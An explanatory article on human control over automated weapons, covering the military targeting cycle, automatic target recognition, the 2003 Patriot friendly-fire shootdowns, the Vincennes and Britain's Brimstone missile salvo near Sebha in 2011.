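# Human control over military AI and autonomous weapons in the early 2010s

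## How an attack is decided, and what machines could do by 2010

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that can pick out and attack a target once switched on, with no further decision by a person. The US Navy has had guns that can do something like this since 1980, to shoot down incoming missiles. Between about 2010 and 2015, the issue grew well beyond missile defense. The United States was flying armed drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere, often with crews on the other side of the world. The drones sent back more video than analysts could watch, and military planners wrote openly about handing more of the work to machines. Human rights groups called for a ban, the Pentagon issued a 2012 policy directive with its own definition of an autonomous weapon, and in 2014 governments began to discuss the matter at the United Nations.

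Most weapons in service in those years followed rules that engineers had written by hand. Machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from many examples, was used mainly in research laboratories and in intelligence work, such as the American search for couriers in Pakistani phone records.

### The stages of an attack

In 2010, US forces used the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual *JP 3-60*, dated April 2007 and later revised as *Joint Targeting* (2013). When a target turns up unexpectedly, for example when a drone films a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher, the manual gives six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

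Finding the truck means only noticing that it may deserve attention. Staff then choose whether to pursue it at once, hand it to the slower process for planned attacks, keep watching, or drop it and perhaps add it to a no-strike list. Software could already propose candidates at this step. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by outside advisers to the US defence secretary, concluded that programs could point analysts to areas of interest in fairly varied conditions, but could recognise an object by themselves only if it was well specified and conditions were favourable.

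To fix the truck, the staff turn more sensors on it, locate it as exactly as the weapon requires, identify it, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. An error at this point is hard to correct because the next step starts from what the manual calls a "confirmed target". Tracking is the step that suits a machine best, because the task is to follow the same object from one moment to the next. If the machine loses the truck, people have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

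The step confusingly named "target" is the decision to attack. Personnel check the attack against the commander's guidance, the law, the list of forbidden targets and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when its members may use force. They match a weapon to the truck and assess the risks, and someone with the authority approves the strike. A computer can do much of this, such as comparing a position with a list or working out which aircraft can arrive in time, but armed forces said they would keep approval for people. The order, the shot (which a machine can carry out) and a damage assessment follow, with a recommendation on whether to attack again.

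One machine can carry out the whole sequence. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the US Navy's description of the Phalanx, a ship's gun dating from 1980, which by itself performs "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions", nearly the same steps that the Joint Chiefs' manual lists. The Phalanx can do this because its task is narrow, since few harmless things approach a warship at the speed of a missile. People still decide beforehand where to switch it on and what it should treat as a threat. The manual also allows ordinary attacks to move faster. When the aircraft that detects a target can also strike it, finding and fixing may happen almost together, and approval may take much less time.

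### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers of the period sorted weapons by the person's place in this sequence. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack; the armed drones of the time worked this way. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks and nobody can approve or stop the attack. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that it made no difference. The Pentagon used different terms, and Human Rights Watch (2013) explained that its own "human-in-the-loop" weapons were called "semi-autonomous" in the US directive.

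The labels describe who can approve or refuse an attack, but little about what that person knows. The clearest example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board, so there was a human in the loop. The ship's Aegis system, which uses radar and computers to follow many aircraft at once, also had accurate data, according to the papers of the official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988).

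Rogers received different information. A crew member announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, possibly because his equipment was still set to the area of the airport and had picked up another plane's identification signal. Another crew member began reporting 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire that the aircraft was descending, but it was climbing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted when the inquiry's findings came out. Rogers was fighting a gun battle with small boats at the time and had less than five minutes to decide what to do about the plane.

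The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe, reviewed the inquiry and thought Rogers had acted reasonably. He doubted that the altitude error had decided the outcome, because so much else looked threatening. He said Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft"; people still had to do that. He also suggested exploring a way to show on the ship's large display whether a contact was ascending or descending. Rogers had full authority to refuse to fire, but he could check almost nothing his crew told him.

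Sources can also disagree about which label fits a weapon. In 2005 the United States sent a land version of the Phalanx, known as C-RAM, to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication cited by Human Rights Watch, a human operator certifies each target, which would put the person in the loop. Peter W. Singer, who writes on military robotics, described an operator who could only veto an attack and had half a second to do so, which would put the person on the loop. Singer added that few operators care to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. This is called automation bias. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. When an operator has only half a second, it is hard to say how much of the failure to step in comes from bias and how much from lack of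 time. People can also make the opposite mistake, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they disbelieved a machine that was right.

The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop sorting machines into levels of autonomy, because a system does many things at once. A drone may hold its course without help while a person approves every shot, so it operates at more than one level at the same time, and the mix can change from one phase of a mission to the next. The board wanted designers to ask whether the computer or the person was responsible for each function in each phase.

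### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has three rules that apply to the truck. A casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarizes them. Distinction means an attacker may aim only at combatants and other fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including checking that the target is what it seems to be.

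Recognising an object is sometimes enough to apply the rule of distinction. A tank, for example, is a military objective whatever it is doing. But the usual definition, which the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia takes from the treaty Additional Protocol I, covers objects that contribute to military action by their "nature, location, purpose or use". A truck or a bridge may qualify by use alone, and an image does not show an object's purpose. People are harder to classify than objects. Human Rights Watch gives the example of telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, which depends on reading intentions. All of these are questions of fact, though difficult ones.

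Proportionality is the rule that clearly requires a value judgement. Software can estimate how many people are standing near the truck, but it cannot measure whether killing three of them would be "excessive" for destroying one rocket launcher, because human lives and military advantage have no common unit. People can do some of the weighing in advance, and the US manual lists guidance on estimating collateral damage among the things staff must have before they approve a strike. A machine could apply a limit of that kind, but this would not settle whether the limit still made sense for this truck on this road.

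Precautions fall somewhere between the two. Checking a target again is largely a technical matter, but how much delay, or how much risk to one's own troops, still counts as feasible depends partly on what one is willing to give up. Queguiner's legal review of these duties treats Article 57 of the same protocol as their main source. The article places them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to assume that someone makes these decisions.

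### How software recognises a target

Automatic target recognition is software that matches sensor data to types of target. In the hand-built version, engineers work out how a particular tank should look to a radar or a heat camera from different angles and store the results as templates. The program scores each new image against the templates and reports a tank when a score passes a threshold. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) describes template matching as the usual method at the time, but one that becomes slower and more complicated with each new type of target and each change in the surroundings. Many of the programs also searched only for military equipment, so they were of little use against fighters who drove ordinary pickups.

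Machine learning uses labelled examples instead of a hand-written template. People label a large number of images ("tank", "bus", "nothing"), and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. It then classifies images it has not seen. Engineers can read and debate a hand-written rule, but they mostly have to test a learned one to find out how it behaves. The Defense Science Board was nevertheless convinced that learning generally gave better results. The leading driverless vehicles in the desert and city races organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, all relied on it heavily, while commercial unmanned vehicles hardly used it at all. The board named labelling as a main obstacle because experts had to go through the examples by hand. It listed some ways to reduce this work, such as letting the program select the images from which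 it would learn most.

Both kinds of program have a false alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets they wrongly flag, and a miss rate, which is the share of real targets they fail to flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate, so someone has to decide which error is worse. A crew defending a ship will mostly fear misses, while a crew hunting one truck in a town should worry more about false alarms.

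Low error rates can also mislead when targets are rare. In a hypothetical district with 10,000 vehicles, 10 of them carrying launchers, a program with a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% would flag 9 of the launchers and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless vehicles. Only about one in twelve of the vehicles flagged to the operator would carry a launcher, even though the program would classify about 99% of all the vehicles correctly.

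In the board's account, image recognition was not very good outside easy conditions. Most software still could not interpret an activity as it unfolded over time. Ground vehicles that steered by measuring distances had trouble distinguishing a bush they could drive over from a rock they had to avoid.

The board finished collecting its evidence in October 2011, a year too early to include a large advance in image recognition. Civilian researchers measured progress with ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed for each picture. The best entry of 2011 was wrong about 26% of the time. In the autumn of 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a learning program made of many layers of simple connected units, that was wrong about 15% of the time. The runner-up's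 error rate was still 26%. By 2015 the best programs had error rates below 4%. In 2016 another study by the same board, which the blog post *Defense Science Board report on Autonomous Systems* (2016) excerpts, concluded that advances in artificial intelligence had brought autonomy to a "tipping point" in value.

The contest used ordinary photographs, mostly of things people had meant to photograph. Recognising a half-hidden vehicle through a heat camera from several miles away is a different problem, with far fewer labelled examples to learn from. Weapons already in service kept using their existing rules.

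### What US planners expected

The Air Force's flight plan, which the service's civilian and military heads signed in May 2009, was the bolder of the two American documents. "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", the U.S. Air Force wrote, meaning that they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. One reason was speed, since the planners expected that by 2047 machines would go from observing to acting in millionths or billionths of a second. Another was manpower, since one pilot might direct several aircraft. The planners scheduled automatic attacks on targets for the plan's final period, from 2025 to 2047.

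The planners made permission for a machine to take lethal decisions "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions", including who would be responsible for mistakes. They wanted that discussion to happen soon, so that it could guide the technology's development. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops, and the people monitoring the machine would be able to override it instantly.

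That last promise seems hard to reconcile with the forecast about speed, because a person watching can call off the rest of a mission but can't veto a shot that a machine decided on in a millionth of a second. The planners also knew that remote control depends on a radio link that an enemy may jam. They wanted to keep crewed aircraft in case the links failed or the political will for autonomous strikes was missing. The Air Force replaced the whole plan in February 2014 with its *RPA Vector* (2014).

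In July 2012 the Defense Science Board was more worried that the forces were not properly using the machines they already had. Automatic take-off and landing, route planning and returning to base after a lost signal all worked, but the services used them unevenly. The board was reassuring about the human role, writing that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". But "at some level" covers both a Phalanx, whose crew may do no more than switch it on and watch, and a drone whose crew approves every missile.

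According to the board's report, operators who distrusted a machine left useful functions switched off, and those who trusted it too much were surprised by what it did. The board partly blamed rushed deployment: commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan needed the equipment urgently, there was little time for exercises beforehand, and troops often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat.

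## The Patriot missile system: people supervising automatic fire

The Patriot is an air-defence missile system that the US Army has fielded since January 1984. Its computer can either wait for a soldier to approve each launch or fire unless a soldier stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The inquiries into these incidents recorded, in unusual detail, what the people supervising the weapon could see and what they could have stopped.

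### From radar contact to launch

A Patriot battery consists mainly of a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits at screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. It does this without machine learning, by comparing the object's speed, position and flight path with criteria that engineers have programmed by hand. The battery also sends the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio message that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically.

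The next step depends on the system's mode, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks the threatening tracks, but the crew must order the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer fires at anything that meets the set criteria and the crew can only halt the engagement, so the human is on the loop. A soldier who approves a shot in semi-automatic mode may still be approving a label that the computer chose. After launch, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the missile flies towards a predicted meeting point, receives corrections by radio and tracks the target with its own radar at the end. The crew can abort it in flight.

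*Patriot Wars*, by the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could accept a high risk of mistakes because they would have been fighting a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to misidentify something. Hawley, who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, recalls that the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode at all.

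That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles because a person could not keep up with all the steps of intercepting a ballistic missile. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds the Patriots stopped, but the Army was pleased with the result. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default. The guidance warned that crews would have very little time once the computer had classified a track as a ballistic missile, and in the Tornado case the crew had about a minute.

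### The Tornado

The Tornado's pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and its navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, both died, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003). Late on 22 March 2003 they were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the aircraft had begun its descent.

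The symbol was wrong because the criteria for assigning it were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet descending towards that airfield happened to meet them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The aircraft's IFF had also failed without anyone noticing. Ground staff had tested its encrypted mode before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the second code might not have helped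 if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power.

Nobody outside the battery was well placed to correct the crew. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the others, not that it fired automatically. The board believed that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

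The crew could have stopped the attack by waiting, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waited risked being killed if the computer was right. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. Central Command found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes.

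The Ministry of Defence did not state which mode the battery was in, but it wrote that the crew launched the missile. This fits Kahn and colleagues' finding that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. If the battery was in that mode, a human was in the loop when the Tornado was shot down.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready again.

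Lieutenant Nathan White was a 30-year-old Navy pilot flying from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns. On 2 April a Patriot killed him near Karbala as he returned from a mission.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of how this happened, which is one of two. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how the batteries had confused a jet with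 a much faster missile.

According to Hawley, the original track was a false ballistic missile produced by radar interference, not the jet. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile then searched for its target with its own seeker and, since there was no ballistic missile, found White's aircraft instead.

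In Central Command's account, people ordered an attack on the wrong target, but in Hawley's, nobody knowingly ordered an attack. Hawley's account is later and comes from one person, but he led the Army's study of crew performance after the shootings and spoke to members of the inquiry. His account also explains what Central Command left open. If interference caused the tracks at both batteries, the second report did not independently confirm the first, though it must have seemed to.

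The crews had seen false tracks before. A 2004 article in the AI Incident Database quotes a journalist, Riggs, who was in a Patriot command post when a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Some of the supposed missiles the operators had been watching were friendly aircraft, and others did not exist.

The tactical director could have prevented White's death by keeping the launchers on standby, or possibly by aborting the missile in flight. An Army board believed there was enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

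### Why the crews trusted the screen

Patriot performed its main task well in 2003. In the unclassified summary of a secret report, the Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused any damage.

Coalition aircraft, however, made about 41,000 flights in the same skies, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Wrongly shooting down two in 41,000 is a very low error rate, but because real targets were so rare, those two made up nearly a fifth of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. The Defense Science Board described the operating procedure as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not make. It also wrote that the military's encrypted IFF had performed very poorly,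 as it had in many exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

Hawley put more weight on how the Army had prepared its people. His 1992 paper had warned about automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong. After 1991 the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training. The remaining training relied on rote drills, so soldiers learned a procedure for engaging a track but got little practice in questioning one. The British board similarly found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

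The third problem Hawley identified, that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, is harder to fix with money or time. After the shootings, Army general Michael Vane asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." During the long quiet period, an operator's attention drifts and he loses track of the situation. He then has only seconds to understand it and overrule the computer. Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect anyone to do this reliably. Patriot's automatic mode made the problem worse because it gave operators few points at which they could influence what the computer did next.

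Evidence on automation bias is mixed on whether more experienced crews would solve the problem. In research on breast scans, less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's advice, but a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* discusses both results without generalising from the radiologists. Neither group was operating a weapon, and there are too few Patriot cases to separate the effect of bias from the effects of fear, time pressure and missing information.

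The Army later added more checks on engagement decisions, and instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question a classification. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. But training did not get much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became highly skilled at the job, and as of 2017 similar errors still appeared in software tests whenever events departed from the script.

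### The *Vincennes* and Iron Dome

The crew of the *Vincennes*, by contrast, misread correct data. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, give a likely reason the crew thought the climbing airliner was descending. Aegis had first given the airliner track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match another ship's number, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descending plane. The captain did not know about the change, and a senior officer who could have checked the altitude did not do so.

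Another American ship nearby, the frigate *Sides*, had no Aegis system but received the same radar data through a data link. Its captain did not fire, because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The comparison is imperfect, since the *Vincennes* was also fighting gunboats at the time, but it shows that people with the same correct data could make different decisions. The Navy spent seven years on research that led to changes in the displays. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so a crew that trusted it completely would have known that the plane was climbing but would still have had to work out what it was. Kahn and colleagues present the case as one of too little trust in a machine, but they write that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, which it could not do.

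Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, intercepts short-range rockets and shells. According to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, the system detects a rocket and sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide almost at once whether to fire. If the operator does nothing, Iron Dome does not launch, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode does. This protects stray aircraft when the crew is inattentive, but it may also let a rocket hit a town. With so little time to decide, an operator may get into the habit of firing whenever the computer recommends it. Bode and Watts are sceptical of the reputation Iron Dome and the Phalanx have for posing no problem of human control.

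### How much supervision was worth

Critics of autonomous weapons argued in the early 2010s that a person can be nominally in charge of a weapon but have very little control over it. The experience with Patriot supports their argument. Hawley, who does not oppose automatic air defence, wrote that officials considered the requirement for human control met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station", and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

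Bode and Watts extended the argument to air defence in general. They catalogued 28 systems from public sources and studied several shootdowns in detail. In automatic mode, several of the short-range weapons can engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. They argue that as engineers handed more tasks to machines, the operator's job shrank to a few decisions that were too hard to make well, and armed forces came to treat this as normal. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system works and where it fails, know the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output.

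The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all of these points. They trusted the computer too much, but even a very suspicious crew would have had little to check the symbol against, with no proper connection to headquarters and no second IFF code. Bode and Watts examine two airliner shootings in which the crews also had little outside information. The launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, was apparently operating away from its command vehicle. In 2020 an Iranian crew tried to get approval before firing on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. They fired, and all 176 people on board died. Automation bias is a poor explanation for these shootings if the crews had no other information to go on.

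One weakness of the study is that its detailed cases are all disasters. They show how supervision fails but not how often, since inquiries rarely examine crews who correctly held their fire. The study describes its catalogue as indicative because armed forces keep many capabilities and most rules of engagement secret.

Sources also disagree about where to fix the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for real oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service, so they must be built into the design. Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode and its broad missile criteria fit that view. But Kahn and colleagues point out that Aegis has nearly the same modes as Patriot, yet the Navy trained Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement, while the Army trained Patriot crews to rely on the computer. Much of what went wrong in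 2003 was also organisational, such as the missing radio equipment.

The Navy's approach has not prevented accidents either. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, whose two aviators ejected, and narrowly missed another. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the Navy's investigators blamed a quick series of mistakes after a long period of rushed training and failed equipment. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators called the incident "preventable" and thought the crew's physical and mental condition might have made events harder to follow.

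### Whether automatic defence is necessary and lawful

Defenders of these weapons instead concluded that nothing slower can stop a missile attack, and Hawley largely agrees. People who have to approve every shot may be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once. A crew that trusts the computer too little can also get people killed.

The war in Iraq was a weak test of this, since nine missiles in about 30 days is not a mass attack. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder but still recommended more operator control. A compromise that allows automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, and requires approval for everything else, depends on the computer recognising targets correctly. That was roughly the arrangement on 2 April, if Hawley's account is right, and White died because the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

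Tighter control over firing has drawbacks too. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought there would often be too little time to get that approval against a ballistic missile, so the rule more or less took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so this was never tested. The restriction was still in force in 2017.

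The inquiries into the 2003 cases found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had obeyed its rules of engagement, but that does not establish that it obeyed the law. Shooting down an allied warplane by mistake is not in itself a breach of the rule of distinction. An incoming ballistic missile is a lawful target with nobody on board, which is a large part of why automatic defence seemed acceptable and why the Pentagon's 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive systems from its extra review. An older US statute, which Hawley cites, was stricter about defences against long-range missiles early in their flight, and barred funding for systems that could open fire without "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The statute did not cover Patriot's targets.

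The legal difficulty begins when an object on the screen could be an airliner. With a minute or less before impact, operators may be able to do very little of the checking that the law requires. People can do much more in the months beforehand, when they choose the classification criteria, load the codes and decide whether a battery without its radios should be allowed to fire. If automatic missile defence is lawful, it is probably because people did that work properly. Several people had failed to do so for the battery that shot down the Tornado.

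## Britain's Brimstone missile and its 2011 doctrine on unmanned aircraft

Brimstone, a British missile that Royal Air Force (RAF) jets have carried since 2005, can search an area after launch and pick out a tank with its crew inside. Patriot crews, by contrast, used automatic fire against ballistic missiles, which carry no people. Rules of engagement kept the RAF from using Brimstone's search ability in Afghanistan, but RAF jets used it in Libya one morning in September 2011, when they fired about two dozen of the missiles. Six months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note that defined "autonomous" so strictly that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development qualified.

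### How the missile finds a tank

The RAF wanted Brimstone for a war in Europe against the Soviet Union and its allies, in which its planners expected to be heavily outnumbered. According to Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile that arms RAF Typhoons*, they also expected the war to end before anyone could train new aircrews or deliver new aircraft, so each crew had to survive and fly again. A crew that guides a missile with a laser has to keep the target in view until the missile hits, which may keep the aircraft within range of the guns defending the target. The RAF therefore asked for a missile that could guide itself in the last part of its flight. The government cancelled the project in 1990 and revived it in 1992, after the Gulf War. Brimstone entered service on 31 March 2005, long after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

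The missile weighs about 50 kilograms and has a small 94-gigahertz radar in its nose. At that frequency even a small antenna produces a narrow beam, about one degree wide according to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, so the radar gets a detailed image of what is on the ground. Darkness, smoke and dust hardly affect the radar.

Brimstone needs five settings before launch, according to Squadron Leader Jim Mulholland's *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (2006): the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, the point where the missile destroys itself, and the type of attack. Army Technology, a trade publication, describes the flight that follows. The missile cruises at a fixed height above the ground and can delay its search until it has passed a given point, which lets it fly over friendly troops safely. It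 then sweeps the ground ahead and to each side. It attacks if it finds a valid target inside the permitted area, and otherwise flies on and destroys itself.

The software determines what counts as a valid target. Think Defence writes that the guidance system can tell a main battle tank from a truck, and Army Technology writes that it can ignore houses and cars. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, mentions only "target recognition algorithms" that evaluate the radar images. Because engineers developed the seeker in the 1990s, these algorithms probably used hand-built criteria rather than a classifier trained on examples, but CSIS does not specify.

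The crew can also fire several missiles at once. In a column attack, three or six missiles fly along a line of vehicles, and each counts along the line to select a different vehicle. In an area attack, each of 3 to 12 missiles calculates its own patch of ground from the target position and the order of release. Other software reduces the chance that two missiles will hit the same vehicle. Mulholland listed a data link as a future improvement, so the crew presumably could not call a missile back after launch.

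People decide whether to attack, where the Brimstone missile may search, how many missiles to fire and what kind of vehicle to target. The missile identifies vehicles of that kind in the area and selects which one to hit. CSIS also describes a "direct" mode in which the pilot picks the target with the aircraft's sights before firing. This leaves much less to the missile, but the pilot has to be able to see the target.

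Mulholland reported 21 hits from 22 Brimstone missiles, against both stationary and moving targets, in the RAF's own evaluation in 2005. Think Defence gives 30 hits from 31 for RAF tests in California that October. These figures show that the missile rarely missed real targets on a test range, but they don't give a false alarm rate. Measuring one would require harmless vehicles that the radar could mistake for targets, and neither source mentions any.

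### Why Afghanistan needed a laser

The RAF's Brimstone missile was designed to find tanks, but the RAF was soon fighting opponents who had none. FlightGlobal reported that the missile's radar seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the conflicts of the time. Defense Media Network explains that the radar could barely distinguish a school bus full of children from a pickup truck full of insurgents. The rules required a person to watch the attack until impact.

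A sharper radar would not have solved this problem, because a pickup becomes a military objective only through the way people use it. With strict software, the missile would have found almost nothing to attack in Afghanistan, but software loose enough to accept pickups would probably have accepted buses too. A search area around a village was also less predictable than one around a tank column on an empty plain, because other traffic could drive into it after the crew had set it.

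In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a small, precise weapon with a person in the loop. The manufacturer, MBDA, met it by adding a laser seeker to missiles the RAF already had. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. Think Defence quotes a parliamentary answer that put the development cost at £370 million for the original missile and about £10 million for the new version.

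The RAF brought the dual-mode Brimstone into service in December 2008. CSIS dates its first firing to Afghanistan in June 2009, while FlightGlobal puts its first combat use there in 2008. With the laser, an operator chose one vehicle and kept watching it while the missile was in the air. If a child ran into view, the operator could try to move the laser away. Crews over Libya also had help that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked. If they doubted whether a target met the rules, they could talk to staff at NATO's air operations centre in Italy while flying, according to AIN's *Vital Role for British Airpower over Libya* (2011).

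MBDA kept the radar. The crew could choose from the cockpit to use either the laser alone or the laser and radar together. CSIS says the combined setting was for fast vehicles that are hard to hold in a laser beam. In that setting a person still picked the vehicle, and the radar helped the missile follow it. Control over the choice of target therefore depended on the rules of engagement and the crew's settings as much as on the hardware. The older radar-only missiles also remained in the inventory, and commanders could use them if they decided the circumstances allowed it.

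### The salvo near Sebha

Sebha is a desert town about 400 miles south of Tripoli. The town stayed firmly under the control of Muammar Gaddafi's government when Libya split in early 2011, according to the RAF journal article *UK Air Power in Operation Unified Protector, Libya 2011*.

On 13 September, RAF Tornados on patrol found dug-in armoured vehicles near the town and destroyed three, according to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF Tornados destroy former regime vehicles in Libya* (2011). The next day, other Tornados flew from England and fired cruise missiles at a vehicle depot and a group of buildings in and around Sebha. NATO surveillance had confirmed that Gaddafi's troops were using the buildings. At dawn on 15 September, Tornados flew from Italy to Sebha after reports that the troops were shelling civilians. The Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* adds that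 NATO had located "a large concentration of former regime armoured vehicles". AIN calls the site a tank park and reports that commanders approved it for attack.

Two aircraft then fired the older, radar-only missiles. According to Lake's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, the first Tornado fired six, the second fired all twelve it carried, and the first then fired its remaining six, for a total of 24. Think Defence counts 22, and the ministry wrote "some two-dozen". The RAF had never before fired a salvo of Brimstones in combat. The ministry explained that crews in Libya and Afghanistan had previously fired them one at a time with laser guidance.

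The ministry said the radar guided each missile to a separate target. None of the accounts gives the type of attack, but an area attack would fit best, because Mulholland described that type for groups of up to 12 missiles. If it was one, the crews chose the area and the number of missiles, and each missile selected its own vehicle without anyone in either cockpit assigning it.

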